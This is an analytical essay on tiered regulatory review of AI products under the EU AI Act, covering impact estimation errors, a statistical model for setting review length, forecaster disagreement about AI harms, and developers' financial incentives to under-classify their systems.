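# Tiered Review of AI Systems When Impact Estimates Are Unreliable

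## How tiered review works and where the estimates come from

Tiered review is a way of deciding how closely to examine a product before people use it and while they do. Whoever runs the scheme sorts products into a few tiers, and every product in a tier gets the same depth of review. Regulators of banks, medical devices, food businesses and hospitals have worked like this for years, and with the AI Act of 2024 the European Union extended the method to artificial intelligence. The sorting depends on impact, meaning expected harm. Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write expected harm as a sum over every harmful event that a system might cause:

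expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. Someone has to supply these numbers, or a stand-in for them, before the system has much of a record. Often that person works for the developer, who would also bear the cost of a deeper review.

### The parts of a scheme

A hypothetical company of thirty people has built a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, so that recruiters can start at the top of the list. It wants to sell the tool in a country with three tiers of review. A tier 1 system needs only an entry in a public register. For tier 2, the developer also files its test results, which an official reads. Tier 3 adds an outside assessor, who must approve the system before the first sale. Approval takes about four months.

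A system's trigger is the fact or estimate that places it in a tier. In this country it is the number of people a year who will suffer a serious harm, such as losing an interview they should have had: fewer than 10 for tier 1, 10 to 100 for tier 2, and more than 100 for tier 3. Developers make the estimate and assign the tier themselves (self-classification). The company's product manager writes a one-page description of the tool and runs a trial on 2,000 old applications. The tool ranks two people whom employers had hired so low that no recruiter would have read their applications. She expects customers to process 50,000 applications a year. At the same rate, the tool would harm 50 people a year, so she puts it in tier 2. An official reads the file, asks a question about the training data and lets the sale go ahead. After release, the company has to report complaints and yearly volumes,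 and the regulator can move the tool to another tier (reclassification).

Real schemes differ in who applies the trigger. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) reports that firms in England and Ireland often carry out their own environmental risk assessments, while the Portuguese regulator can hire a third party to do them. Food and financial supervisors rely more on the judgement of their own officials.

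The wording of the trigger also matters. If the rule in the example referred to the chance of harm per application, the tool's risk would be one in a thousand, which looks negligible, but the chance that it harms at least one person in a year is close to 100 per cent. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the AI Act's definition of risk doesn't specify which of these events to use, so a developer can choose whichever reading suits it.

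Few schemes ask for expected harm outright. Most use one of four kinds of trigger in its place:

- **Stated use** is the purpose that the developer declares for the product. Medical device rules and much of the AI Act work this way, and the hiring tool's tier would depend heavily on that one-page description.
- **A questionnaire score** adds up points for answers about matters such as how many people a system affects and whether they can appeal.
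- **A compute threshold** is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is easy to count, but a small ranking model would fall far below the numbers that lawmakers have chosen with the largest models in mind.
- **A capability threshold** depends on what a model can do, or what evaluators judge it able to do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The hiring tool would not register here either, whatever it did to applicants.

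### Why regulators sort, and the two errors

Regulators sort because they cannot look at everything. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) reports that England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries, had about 1,400 inspectors for 30,261 providers at 49,528 locations at the time of the study. Two years into a new programme of detailed inspections, its teams had reached just over half of the country's hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Delay also has drawbacks. If the hiring tool had been placed in tier 3, the company would have earned nothing from it during the four months of outside assessment, and recruiters would have kept using their old methods, which may treat applicants worse.

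Modern risk-based regulation owes much to British government. In 2005 the Treasury-sponsored Hampton review endorsed the risk frameworks of the environmental, food, workplace safety and financial regulators and recommended the approach to all the others. A legal duty followed within a few years. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues define risk-based regulation as limiting harms above an acceptable level rather than trying to prevent every harm. Black and Baldwin list the common elements: the regulator sets its objectives, decides how much risk it will tolerate, assesses each firm, gives it a score or rank, and sends staff where the scores are high. Deciding how much risk to tolerate is the uncomfortable step, because the regulator is in effect admitting that some harm will get through.

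A tiered scheme can under-classify a system, putting it in a lower tier than the rules or its true impact warrant, or over-classify it, putting it in too high a tier. Under-classification mostly harms the people the system is used on, in this case applicants who never learn why nobody called, and the regulator is blamed if the mistake becomes public. Over-classification burdens the developer with fees and delay, which also hurt customers who would have gained from the product. Less obviously, it diverts reviewers. Black and Baldwin (2012) observe in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that moving resources to one area means withdrawing them from another, so the months an assessor spends on a harmless system can't be spent on a harmful one. Over-classification is also easier to detect, because the developer knows about it at once and can complain, whereas under-classification may stay hidden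 until someone gets hurt, or permanently.

There is usually a tradeoff between missing dangerous systems and wrongly flagging others, and it is worst when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose ten systems in a thousand belong in the top tier, and a screening method catches nine of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. It sends 108 systems to the top tier, 99 of them by mistake. Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues (2016), in *Accounting for failure*, cite the same difficulty in psychiatry. Violent psychosis is so uncommon that even a risk assessment much better than current ones would flag many more harmless patients than dangerous ones.

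### Four sources of unreliability

The product manager's figure of 50 people a year could be wrong for four separate reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Random error is scatter that would shrink with more evidence. Two bad rankings in 2,000 is such a small count that, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it is compatible with anything from about 6 to about 180 people a year, a range that includes values in all three tiers. Disagreement over what the rules mean can also produce scatter. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the AI Act's classification rules into a web tool with a chain of questions and had 78 staff of one very large company work through it. They note that the EU's device rules rest on decades of practice while the AI rules have little precedent, which leaves more room for honest people to reach different answers.

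Consistent bias pushes every estimate in the same direction, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. The trial counted only people whom employers had hired and missed good applicants whom those employers had wrongly rejected, so its figure would be too low in a trial of any size. Officials have biases too. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators reviewed old assessments and found that their supervisors had routinely overrated the quality of firms' internal controls by about 30 per cent. One regulator then changed the weight it gave to those assessments. Such an adjustment is about the best one can hope for with a bias, and it was possible only because the regulator had kept its predictions and later compared them with what happened.

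Deliberate misreporting is different because people adjust the error to suit the rule. If the manager writes that customers will process 9,000 applications a year, which need not be false, the estimate drops to 9 people and the tool falls into tier 1. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a method that yields a low tier. One of their examples is a developer that treats any harm it has not observed as having probability zero. Such a developer can get the lowest estimate by collecting as little data as possible. Public bodies do similar things. Beaussier and colleagues report that under an early system of star ratings, English hospitals concentrated on the small set of targets that counted towards the stars. One interviewee described hospitals that rolled out the red carpet for inspectors.

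An estimate that was accurate when it was made can become wrong as circumstances change. Suppose a large employer buys the tool, runs 400,000 applications through it and lets it reject the bottom half automatically. The code hasn't changed, but expected harm at the old rate is now 400 people a year, and probably more, since no recruiter reads the rejected applications. Black and Baldwin distinguish activities that are low-risk by nature from those that are low-risk only because someone manages them well. Both kinds can be in the same bottom tier, but the well-managed kind can become dangerous when a manager leaves or grows complacent. Small risks can also add up. The effluent from one farm does little harm, but a regulator that scores farms one at a time may miss the damage that thousands of them do to a river.

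### When a few cases do most of the harm

Estimates of average harm are less reliable when most systems do little damage and a handful do a great deal. Imagine 1,000 similar systems, of which 990 cause one unit of harm each and ten cause 1,000 units each. The true average is about 11. If an analyst studies 50 of them, there is roughly a 60 per cent chance that the sample includes none of the ten, and the analyst will estimate the average at 1. If the sample includes one, the estimate jumps to about 21. No sample of 50 gives an answer near 11, so random error is very large even though the analyst has done nothing wrong.

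Bias becomes harder to find, because finding it requires comparing predictions with outcomes, and for years the outcomes will seem to confirm that everything is fine. Misreporting becomes safer too, because when a developer plays down a disaster that has never happened, there is no record to check the claim against. Changes in use also do more harm, since a modest one can move a system from the 990 into the ten.

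Regulators have faced the problem of unreliable estimates in practice. Beaussier and colleagues note that even the excess deaths of infants after heart surgery in Bristol, and the murders committed by the family doctor Harold Shipman, would not necessarily have stood out at conventional levels of statistical confidence. Gasiola and colleagues criticize the formula that multiplies severity by probability, because an extreme severity times a tiny probability can give a small number and place a potentially catastrophic system in the lowest tier. They suggest assessing severity first and estimating probability only for systems that pass a severity threshold. This helps with rare disasters, but someone still has to judge severity, and that may be the developer.

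### Known problems of risk-based schemes

Better estimates would not remove every difficulty, because a firm's tier depends partly on the agency's own staffing and income. Black and Baldwin argue that "low risk" in practice means low priority for the agency. A regulator may label only as many firms "high risk" as it has staff to handle. Where firms in higher tiers pay higher fees, the agency's need for income can lead it to place more firms in those tiers. A high score also doesn't show where an hour of review would do the most good. In a hypothetical case from their earlier paper, £5,000 of enforcement reduces a well-organised firm's risk from 80 units to 20, but a chaotic firm's only from 90 to 70. A regulator that always chooses the firm with the highest score would spend the money on the chaotic firm and get a third of the reduction.

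The same paper warns of "model myopia", in which officials become attached to a historical set of indicators and stop noticing anything outside it. Its main example is the financial crisis of 2007–9, before which regulators had assumed that packaging loans into securities spread risk and made the system safer. However, Black and Baldwin acknowledge that banks in Australia and Canada came through far better, and supervisors there also used well-developed risk-based systems. This weakens the case against risk-based supervision.

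In a more direct test, Griffiths and colleagues compared the Care Quality Commission's risk scores for hospital trusts, each built from about 150 indicators, with the results of 103 later inspections. Inspectors found poor performance at 39 of the 50 trusts in the higher-risk bands and at 43 of the 53 in the lower-risk bands, so the score did no better than chance. Even with the cut-off that worked best for finding the very worst trusts, it identified 6 of 13. This may be partly because the inspection ratings could be unreliable, and because about four in five trusts performed poorly, which left little variation for any score to predict. But the hospital sector had unusually rich data, and an AI developer classifying a new product will normally have far less.

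Regulators also face risks of their own. *A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) separates societal risks, which threaten people and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulating organisations. The two kinds of risk can call for different tiers. Beaussier and colleagues conclude that risk-based regulation needs clear goals, reliable assessment, enforcement tools that can scale with risk, and political tolerance for harms that everyone agreed in advance to accept. Political tolerance tends to fail first. When the Somerset Levels flooded in 2014, the Environment Agency had a risk-based plan for which defences to fund, but the prime minister announced that money was no object, and £20 million went to local schemes that had failed the agency's cost-benefit test.

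## How much scrutiny an uncertain estimate justifies

A regulator has to decide how long to review a system whose impact estimate may be ten times too high or too low. It could accept the estimate because it has no other, or it could treat the uncertainty as a reason for more review. A fairly simple calculation shows when each approach is right and roughly how many days of review the system should get. The calculation assumes honest errors, since correcting for random noise can't undo deliberate misreporting.

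### Correcting a noisy estimate

One system can do ten or a thousand times the harm of another, so the calculation uses natural logarithms. It assumes that within a group of comparable systems, such as all the hiring tools on a market, the logarithm of true impact follows a bell curve with mean m and variance T. True impact is the expected harm that a perfectly informed assessor would calculate. An assessor's estimate s, also a logarithm, equals the logarithm of true impact plus a random error with variance N.

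The best guess at the true value is a weighted average of the estimate and the group mean:

best guess = ws + (1 − w)m, where w = T / (T + N)

Statisticians call this move toward the average shrinkage. A restaurant with a single five-star review is probably good, but it probably doesn't deserve five stars, because most restaurants don't. When the noise N is small compared with the real differences T, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. As N grows relative to T, w falls toward 0 and the estimate moves closer to the group mean.

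Some uncertainty remains after shrinkage, with variance

v = TN / (T + N)

This matters in the conversion back to dollars, because the average of a lopsided range lies above its middle. A system that is equally likely to do $0.1 million or $10 million of harm has a midpoint of $1 million on the log scale, but its average is about $5 million. For a bell curve on the log scale the correction is half the variance, so the expected impact is

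E = exp(ws + (1 − w)m + v/2)

### From expected impact to days of review

Suppose that each day of review costs c, counting reviewers' pay and whatever users lose by waiting, and that r days of review leave a share exp(−kr) of the harm. The regulator wants the lowest total of cr + E exp(−kr). One more day costs c and removes kE exp(−kr) of expected harm. Review should stop when these are equal, which happens at

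r = (1/k) ln(kE/c)

If kE is less than c, even the first day of review costs more than it saves, so it is best not to review at all. Software engineers have long used this kind of calculation to decide when to stop testing a program and release it. In *Discrete Optimal Testing/Maintenance Policy in a Software Development Project*, Rinsaka and Dohi cite a 1980 paper by Okumoto and Goel that made the same exponential assumption.

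Review time grows with the logarithm of expected impact, so each doubling of expected impact adds the same number of days. It also follows that review always stops when the remaining expected harm has fallen to c/k, however dangerous the system first looked.

Putting the pieces together gives

r = (1/k) [ws + (1 − w)m + v/2 + ln(k/c)]

Noise therefore lowers w, which flattens the curve, so high and low estimates lead to more similar reviews. It also raises v, which lengthens the average review.

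### A worked example

Suppose the median system in the group does $1 million of harm and T is 4, so about two thirds of systems do between $135,000 and $7.4 million. A day of review costs $2,000, and every ten days of review halve the remaining harm, so k is about 0.069. A typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6 when N is 0.25 and about 7 when N is 4.

| Estimate on file | Expected impact if N = 0.25 | Best review | Expected impact if N = 4 | Best review |
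|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $0.13 million | 22 days | $0.86 million | 49 days |
| $1 million | $1.1 million | 53 days | $2.7 million | 66 days |
| $100 million | $86 million | 115 days | $27 million | 99 days |

The best review for systems with the highest estimates is 94 days longer than for those with the lowest when estimates are good, but only 50 days longer when they are poor. Most of that change comes from longer reviews for systems with low estimates. A low estimate from a noisy process is weak evidence of safety, so the system deserves more than twice the review that the same estimate would justify from a reliable process. Averaged over all systems, the best review lengthens from 53 days to 66 when estimates are poor.

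For the highest estimates, noise shortens the best review instead of lengthening it. If the assessor is often wrong by a factor of seven, an estimate of $100 million is probably too high, so the best review is 16 days shorter. The effect reverses at $7.4 million, the mean (not median) impact of the whole group. With N = 4, about three quarters of estimates fall below that figure, so for most systems more noise means a longer review.

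### The value of a second estimate

The model can also be used to estimate the value of better information. If two assessors make independent errors, averaging the logarithms of their estimates halves the noise variance, from 4 to 2. The average optimal review then falls from 65.6 days to 60.8. The remaining harm doesn't change, because review always stops when that harm reaches c/k, here about $28,900. The whole gain is therefore the 4.8 days saved, worth about $9,600 per system. With better estimates, the regulator also moves days from harmless systems to dangerous ones and needs less extra review to guard against its own uncertainty.

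The first estimate is worth about $28,900 compared with having none. A third adds $4,800 and a fourth $2,900. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. At that price, a second human estimate might or might not pay for itself. Automated forecasts cost far less, and Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. He considers how far this success extends to other kinds of questions an open problem, and the harm from a new product is one of those other kinds.

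The value of a second estimate also depends heavily on how independent the two assessors' errors are. It is worth about $4,100 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, but only about $740 if the correlation is 0.9. For two consultants who read the same developer's description and use the same template, the correlation could easily be closer to 0.9.

### Measuring the noise

A regulator can estimate N without knowing any system's true impact. It asks two assessors to rate the same systems separately and takes the difference between their log estimates for each system. The true value cancels, leaving only the two errors, so the average squared difference is 2N. Suppose the assessors differ by factors of 2, 5 and 20 on three systems. The squared log differences are 0.48, 2.59 and 8.97, their average is 4.0, and N is about 2. Three systems are far too few for a usable estimate, but thirty or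 forty would be enough. If N were 4, half of all pairs of estimates would differ by a factor of about 6.7 or more.

The same exercise gives the shrinkage weight, w. If the two assessors' errors are independent, w equals the correlation between their log estimates across systems.

Comparing two assessors' estimates misses any error they share, because it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If both assessors rely on a trial that counted only hired applicants, their estimates will agree closely and both be too low. The difference between the estimates therefore gives a lower bound on how wrong they are, and the actual error may be much larger.

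### Disagreement among people who forecast AI harms

No one seems to have run this exercise on ordinary AI products. The nearest evidence comes from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which mostly concern rare and very large harms. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of respondents answered 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter answered 1 per cent or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

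All 77 were estimating the same quantity, so the spread of their answers is a direct estimate of N. If the answers follow a bell curve on the log scale, their quartiles imply a variance of about 15. With T at 4, the estimate would then get only a fifth of the weight. But the answers are lopsided, with the lower quartile at a sixtieth of the median and the upper quartile at only about three times the median. The upper half alone would imply a variance of about 3. Since large values dominate an expected harm, the smaller figure may be the better guide, though a sample this uneven doesn't really fit the model.

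The same respondents also predicted the results of a trial that gave novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the language-model group would finish all three tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. The median forecast was 16 per cent among superforecasters and 40 per cent among virologists. Every group overestimated the result, so measuring how much they disagreed would not have revealed the error.

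In an earlier survey, forecasters erred in the other direction by underestimating AI capabilities. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about a similar epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern in 18 months of forecasts about AI progress generally. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were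 slightly too optimistic. Forecasters have thus underestimated what models can do and, in at least one trial, overestimated what novices can do with them, so no single correction factor would fix both errors.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less about how soon such systems will arrive. If the same is true of harms, more testing of a model's abilities would reduce the noise in an impact estimate by less than one might hope, because much of that noise would come from predicting the consequences of those abilities.

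Disagreement between experts is only part of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, attributes roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The spread of best guesses leaves out the second half. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that rewording a survey question can change the answers substantially, and that experts have no track record on general AI by which to calibrate them. The answers also depend on which outcome is being forecast. In the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by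 2100 was 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the worried group. For severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, a much broader category, the same groups answered 30 and 40 per cent.

AI forecasts agree more closely than human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading AI models for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, with a median of 6, while the human experts' median on a similar question was 2. A fivefold range among four forecasters suggests an N of about 0.6, far below the human figures. But developers train these models on much the same text, so the models' errors are probably correlated. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) found that a set of AI forecasts of asset returns tended to have larger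 errors when the forecasts disagreed widely, but a forecast of no change also had larger errors at those times, to nearly the same degree, and close agreement among the AI forecasts was not a sign of skill.

### Testing the model

If estimates carry no information, N is effectively infinite, w is zero and every system gets the same review. The regulator gains nothing by sorting systems by their scores. In the example, each review takes 80 days, which is 29 more than the average of 51 if the regulator knew every true impact. The English hospital scores that predicted inspection results no better than chance were close to this extreme.

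The model also assumes that the regulator can buy as many review days as it wants at $2,000 each. A regulator usually has a fixed staff, and a shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher price. Each doubling of the daily price c shortens every review by ten days. If there are only enough reviewers for an average of 46 days when N = 4, the effective price is $8,000 a day, and reviews of 49, 66 and 99 days fall to 29, 46 and 79. The 20 days lost are two fifths of the review for the system with the lowest estimate and one fifth for the system with the highest. As the price rises further, the systems with the lowest estimates get no review.

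Real schemes use tiers, which turn the smooth curve into steps. With N = 4, a regulator could use three tiers, divided at estimates of about $0.3 million and $10 million, with reviews of 47, 71 and 98 days. These would still capture about four fifths of the benefit that the full curve gets from using the estimate, and two well-placed tiers would capture nearly two thirds. Noisy estimates can't support fine distinctions anyway. The steps cause problems at the boundaries, where a system estimated at $11 million gets four weeks more review than one at $9 million.

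When a tier's review has to fit many systems, it is better for the review to be too long than too short. In the example, reviewing a system for 20 days too long wastes about $18,000, while stopping 20 days too early costs about $47,000 because the remaining harm quadruples. For errors of 40 days, the figures are $53,000 and $353,000.

A more serious problem concerns the exponential curve that links days of review to harm. Rinsaka and Dohi fitted three standard curves to one record of software testing, in which testers had found 351 faults in 41 weeks. The curve closest to the exponential gave a best testing time of 115 weeks, and the other two gave 59 and 39. All three fitted the record reasonably well, but they implied that about 62, 13 and 1 faults remained, and the best testing time depends on that number. Reviewers of AI systems have less data than this record provides.

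Less effective review can justify a longer review. If remaining harm halves every 20 days instead of every ten, the best review for a $1 million estimate with N = 4 rises from 66 days to 111. The best length falls to zero only when review is nearly useless, with a halving time above roughly 940 days. Review may also work well on some faults and not at all on others. Suppose no reviewer can reduce half the harm. For the system with the $100 million estimate, the best review shortens by only ten days, to 89, but about $13.6 million of expected harm remains afterwards. More days of review won't help, so the regulator would have to restrict the system's use or refuse it.

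### When the expected value breaks down

The correction v/2 assumes known variances. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) examines what happens when people have to infer a variance from a limited number of observations, with climate change as the main example. If the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve with known variance, the expected value is finite and contains the same half-variance term. If the variance is unknown, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of an extreme outcome then falls only as a power of its distance from the centre, while the loss grows exponentially, so the expected value is infinite.

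Economists call this the dismal theorem. It holds for any finite number of observations, so strictly speaking it applies to a regulator that estimates N from forty pairs of assessments. Taken literally, it implies that E is infinite for every system and that the best amount of review is also infinite.

Nobody can act on an infinite sum, and Weitzman doesn't propose to. He makes it finite by limiting the possible loss, using something like the value of a statistical life but for civilization as a whole. The answer then depends heavily on this limit, which evidence can hardly determine. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

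The tail affects review length less than the theorem suggests, because r grows with the logarithm of E. With an estimate of $1 million and N = 4, the system would get 66 days of review. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance that it causes $100 billion of damage raises the best review length to 118 days. If the worst case is $10 trillion, the best length is 184 days. A hundredfold disagreement about the limit on damage therefore changes the review by 66 days, which is a lot for a developer but finite. The regulator still has to choose a limit, and a model that leaves out the tail will give a review that is months too short.

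### Precaution and proportionality

The formula is a form of proportionality, the principle that effort should follow expected harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the ISO 31000 risk management standard as advising readers to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocate effort in proportion. The formula is only loosely proportional, because the best amount of review grows with the logarithm of expected harm. Under the precautionary view, a regulator should not wait for good evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible, and the developer should have to show that the system is safe.

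The precautionary and proportional approaches overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. The term v/2 is a precautionary adjustment that follows directly from a proportional calculation, and it lengthens most reviews when estimates get worse. Weitzman goes further, arguing that, other things being equal, anyone who dislikes risk should give more weight to tiny probabilities of extreme events when those probabilities are vaguer. He is criticizing the habit of ignoring such probabilities because they aren't statistically significant.

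Shrinkage and precaution disagree about high estimates. Shrinkage shortens the review of the $100 million system because its assessor is unreliable, and a precautionary regulator would find that perverse. The objection has force if nobody knows the group average, m. There may be hundreds of products comparable to a hiring tool but none comparable to a new kind of system, in which case m is a guess and T should be larger. With T = 16 and N = 4, the estimate gets four fifths of the weight and the $100 million system gets 127 days of review, more than it got when estimates were good. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether comparable cases exist, which is partly a factual matter.

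Reviewing some systems for longer as a precaution also leaves less time for the others. Suppose a regulator has enough staff to review systems for 66 days on average, and decides that one in five might conceivably cause a catastrophe and must have 184 days. The others then get about 36 days on average, and the expected harm left in each rises almost eightfold, from $28,900 to about $225,000. That could still be right if the catastrophes are real possibilities, but not if "might conceivably" means only that no one has ruled them out.

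A precautionary rule needs a threshold, and current estimates are a weak basis for one. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk frameworks would call that level of risk intolerable and require action even at disproportionate cost. They also warn that these averages summarize beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that small changes to the wording of the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line.

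How much scrutiny an estimate justifies also depends on the outcome being estimated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1 per cent if AI progressed slowly and 5 per cent if it progressed rapidly. A rule covering every system that could lead to the smaller event might cover much of the market.

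The case for precaution is strongest where the formula fails, which happens when review can't affect most of the harm, or when a rare disaster makes up nearly all of E and no one can justify an upper limit on its size. In those cases extra days of review accomplish little, and the choice is whether to allow the system at all. In other cases the proportional calculation seems better, provided the regulator includes v/2 and doesn't treat a low estimate from an unreliable source as proof of safety.

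## Why and how developers under-classify

Shrinkage corrects for honest errors, but a developer that classifies its own system also has a financial reason to err low. A lower tier means less paperwork, lower fees and often an earlier launch. Under a simple economic model of deterrence, under-classifying pays when

S > pF

where S is what the firm saves by being in the lower tier, p is the probability that an authority detects the misclassification and penalizes it, and F is the size of the penalty. The same condition applies to banks and aircraft makers that supply their own risk estimates. For AI developers in the EU, there are rough figures for S and F but none for p, because lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. As the appliedAI Institute for Europe notes in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the new date for stand-alone systems is December 2027.

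### The AI Act's costs and fines

The usual source for S is the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda et al., 2021). It estimates that a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. Much of this is for a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. A company that already has one would pay €159,000 to €202,000. In either case, about €71,000 recurs every year, mostly for the salary of someone who keeps the system up to date.

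These figures rest largely on interviews with one expert at Philips who knew the cost of complying with the EU's medical device rules. In a workshop survey, six of eleven respondents called his estimates the most realistic, though most experts at the workshop thought the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low. The figures also include outside audits, which most systems on the final Act's high-risk list don't need. Without audits, the range for the 50-person company is about €156,000 to €231,000. Smaller companies would not pay much less. By the study's method, one with ten employees and no quality system would still pay at least €177,000, including audits.

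People disagreed from the start about whether to count the quality system. According to Khari Johnson's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a *WIRED* article, Commission staff left it out of the official impact assessment. They argued that most AI companies already had one, so including it would be "misleading". Their claim is probably least true of start-ups, which are less likely to have one, according to the Commission's own study.

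*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, gives a newer, higher figure of €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The figure comes from *European AI Standards*, for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI. Over three years, the cost would be €900,000, compared with roughly €360,000 to €460,000 using the Commission study's figures. The newer figure may be somewhat high, because companies that want lighter rules have a reason to quote high costs.

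Recent legislation should lower S for small firms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, extends a simplified quality system from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. Setting up the system is the largest one-off cost in the 2021 estimate, at €60,000 to €120,000 for a 50-person company. Cheaper compliance reduces the temptation to under-classify, as a higher fine would, provided the simpler system still protects people.

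Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for providers who breach their high-risk obligations at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The table shows the chance of detection at which the maximum fine would cancel out a saving of €300,000.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection that offsets €300,000 |
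|---|---|---|
| €2 million (small firm) | €60,000 | impossible |
| €10 million (small firm) | €300,000 | 100% |
| €50 million (medium-sized firm) | €1.5 million | 20% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 2% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 0.1% |

A firm with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000, a fifth of what it saves. On this simple condition, the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, and the same is true of any small firm with a turnover below €10 million. An authority may also impose much less than the maximum.

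The estimate of S leaves out the cost of launching late, which the European Commission's study mentions but does not quantify. Including that cost weakens the deterrent for large companies, for which the fine otherwise looks more than adequate. Suppose a product would earn €1 million a month and a deeper review delays it by four months. S then rises from €0.3 million to €4.3 million, and a €15 million fine deters the company only if the chance of detection is above 29 per cent.

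### Delay, reputation and doubt

The condition S > pF assumes that a firm keeps its savings after an authority catches it. Normally the firm must then comply, so it has only postponed the set-up cost. Suppose the firm with a €2 million turnover has 50 employees and would pay about €200,000 to set up compliance and €71,400 a year to maintain it. If an authority catches it after two years, it has avoided about €143,000 in running costs. Postponing the set-up cost is worth another €35,000 if the firm borrows at 10 per cent. Even after the maximum fine, it is about €118,000 better off than if it had complied from the start. Even if detection were certain, it would deter this firm only if it came within about eight months. Start-ups also often abandon a product before anyone examines it, and so never pay the set-up cost.

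The fine is only part of F. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a German foundation's study based on 15 interviews and a focus group in autumn 2025, quotes a medical software company as saying that some tenders it now receives require a product to meet every legal requirement that applies now or may apply in future. A firm that signs such a clause for a misclassified product may owe its customer damages and lose the customer. People harmed by the system might also sue, although the EU has withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability, a decision that civil society groups criticize.

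Interviewees in the same study expected little enforcement at first. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, predicted that authorities would lack the staff to bring cases, which would amount to an unofficial pause. A hiring software company complained that firms that take the law seriously spend heavily on it while others ignore it. S depends partly on what competitors do. If rivals classify low and customers don't notice, an honest firm has higher costs and launches later than they do, which gives it another reason to classify low.

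A firm can also under-classify without lying if the rules leave room for doubt. The appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify 628 German AI start-ups from their public descriptions, using a language model and legal reviewers, and could not determine the class of 69. Some descriptions lacked detail, and in other cases the class depended on how a customer would use the product. To penalize such a firm, an authority has to examine the system and then establish that the stricter reading of the rules applies. If the chance of an examination is 5 per cent and the chance that the stricter reading prevails is 40 per cent, p is only 2 per cent. F may also be lower, because under Article 99 the fine depends partly on whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

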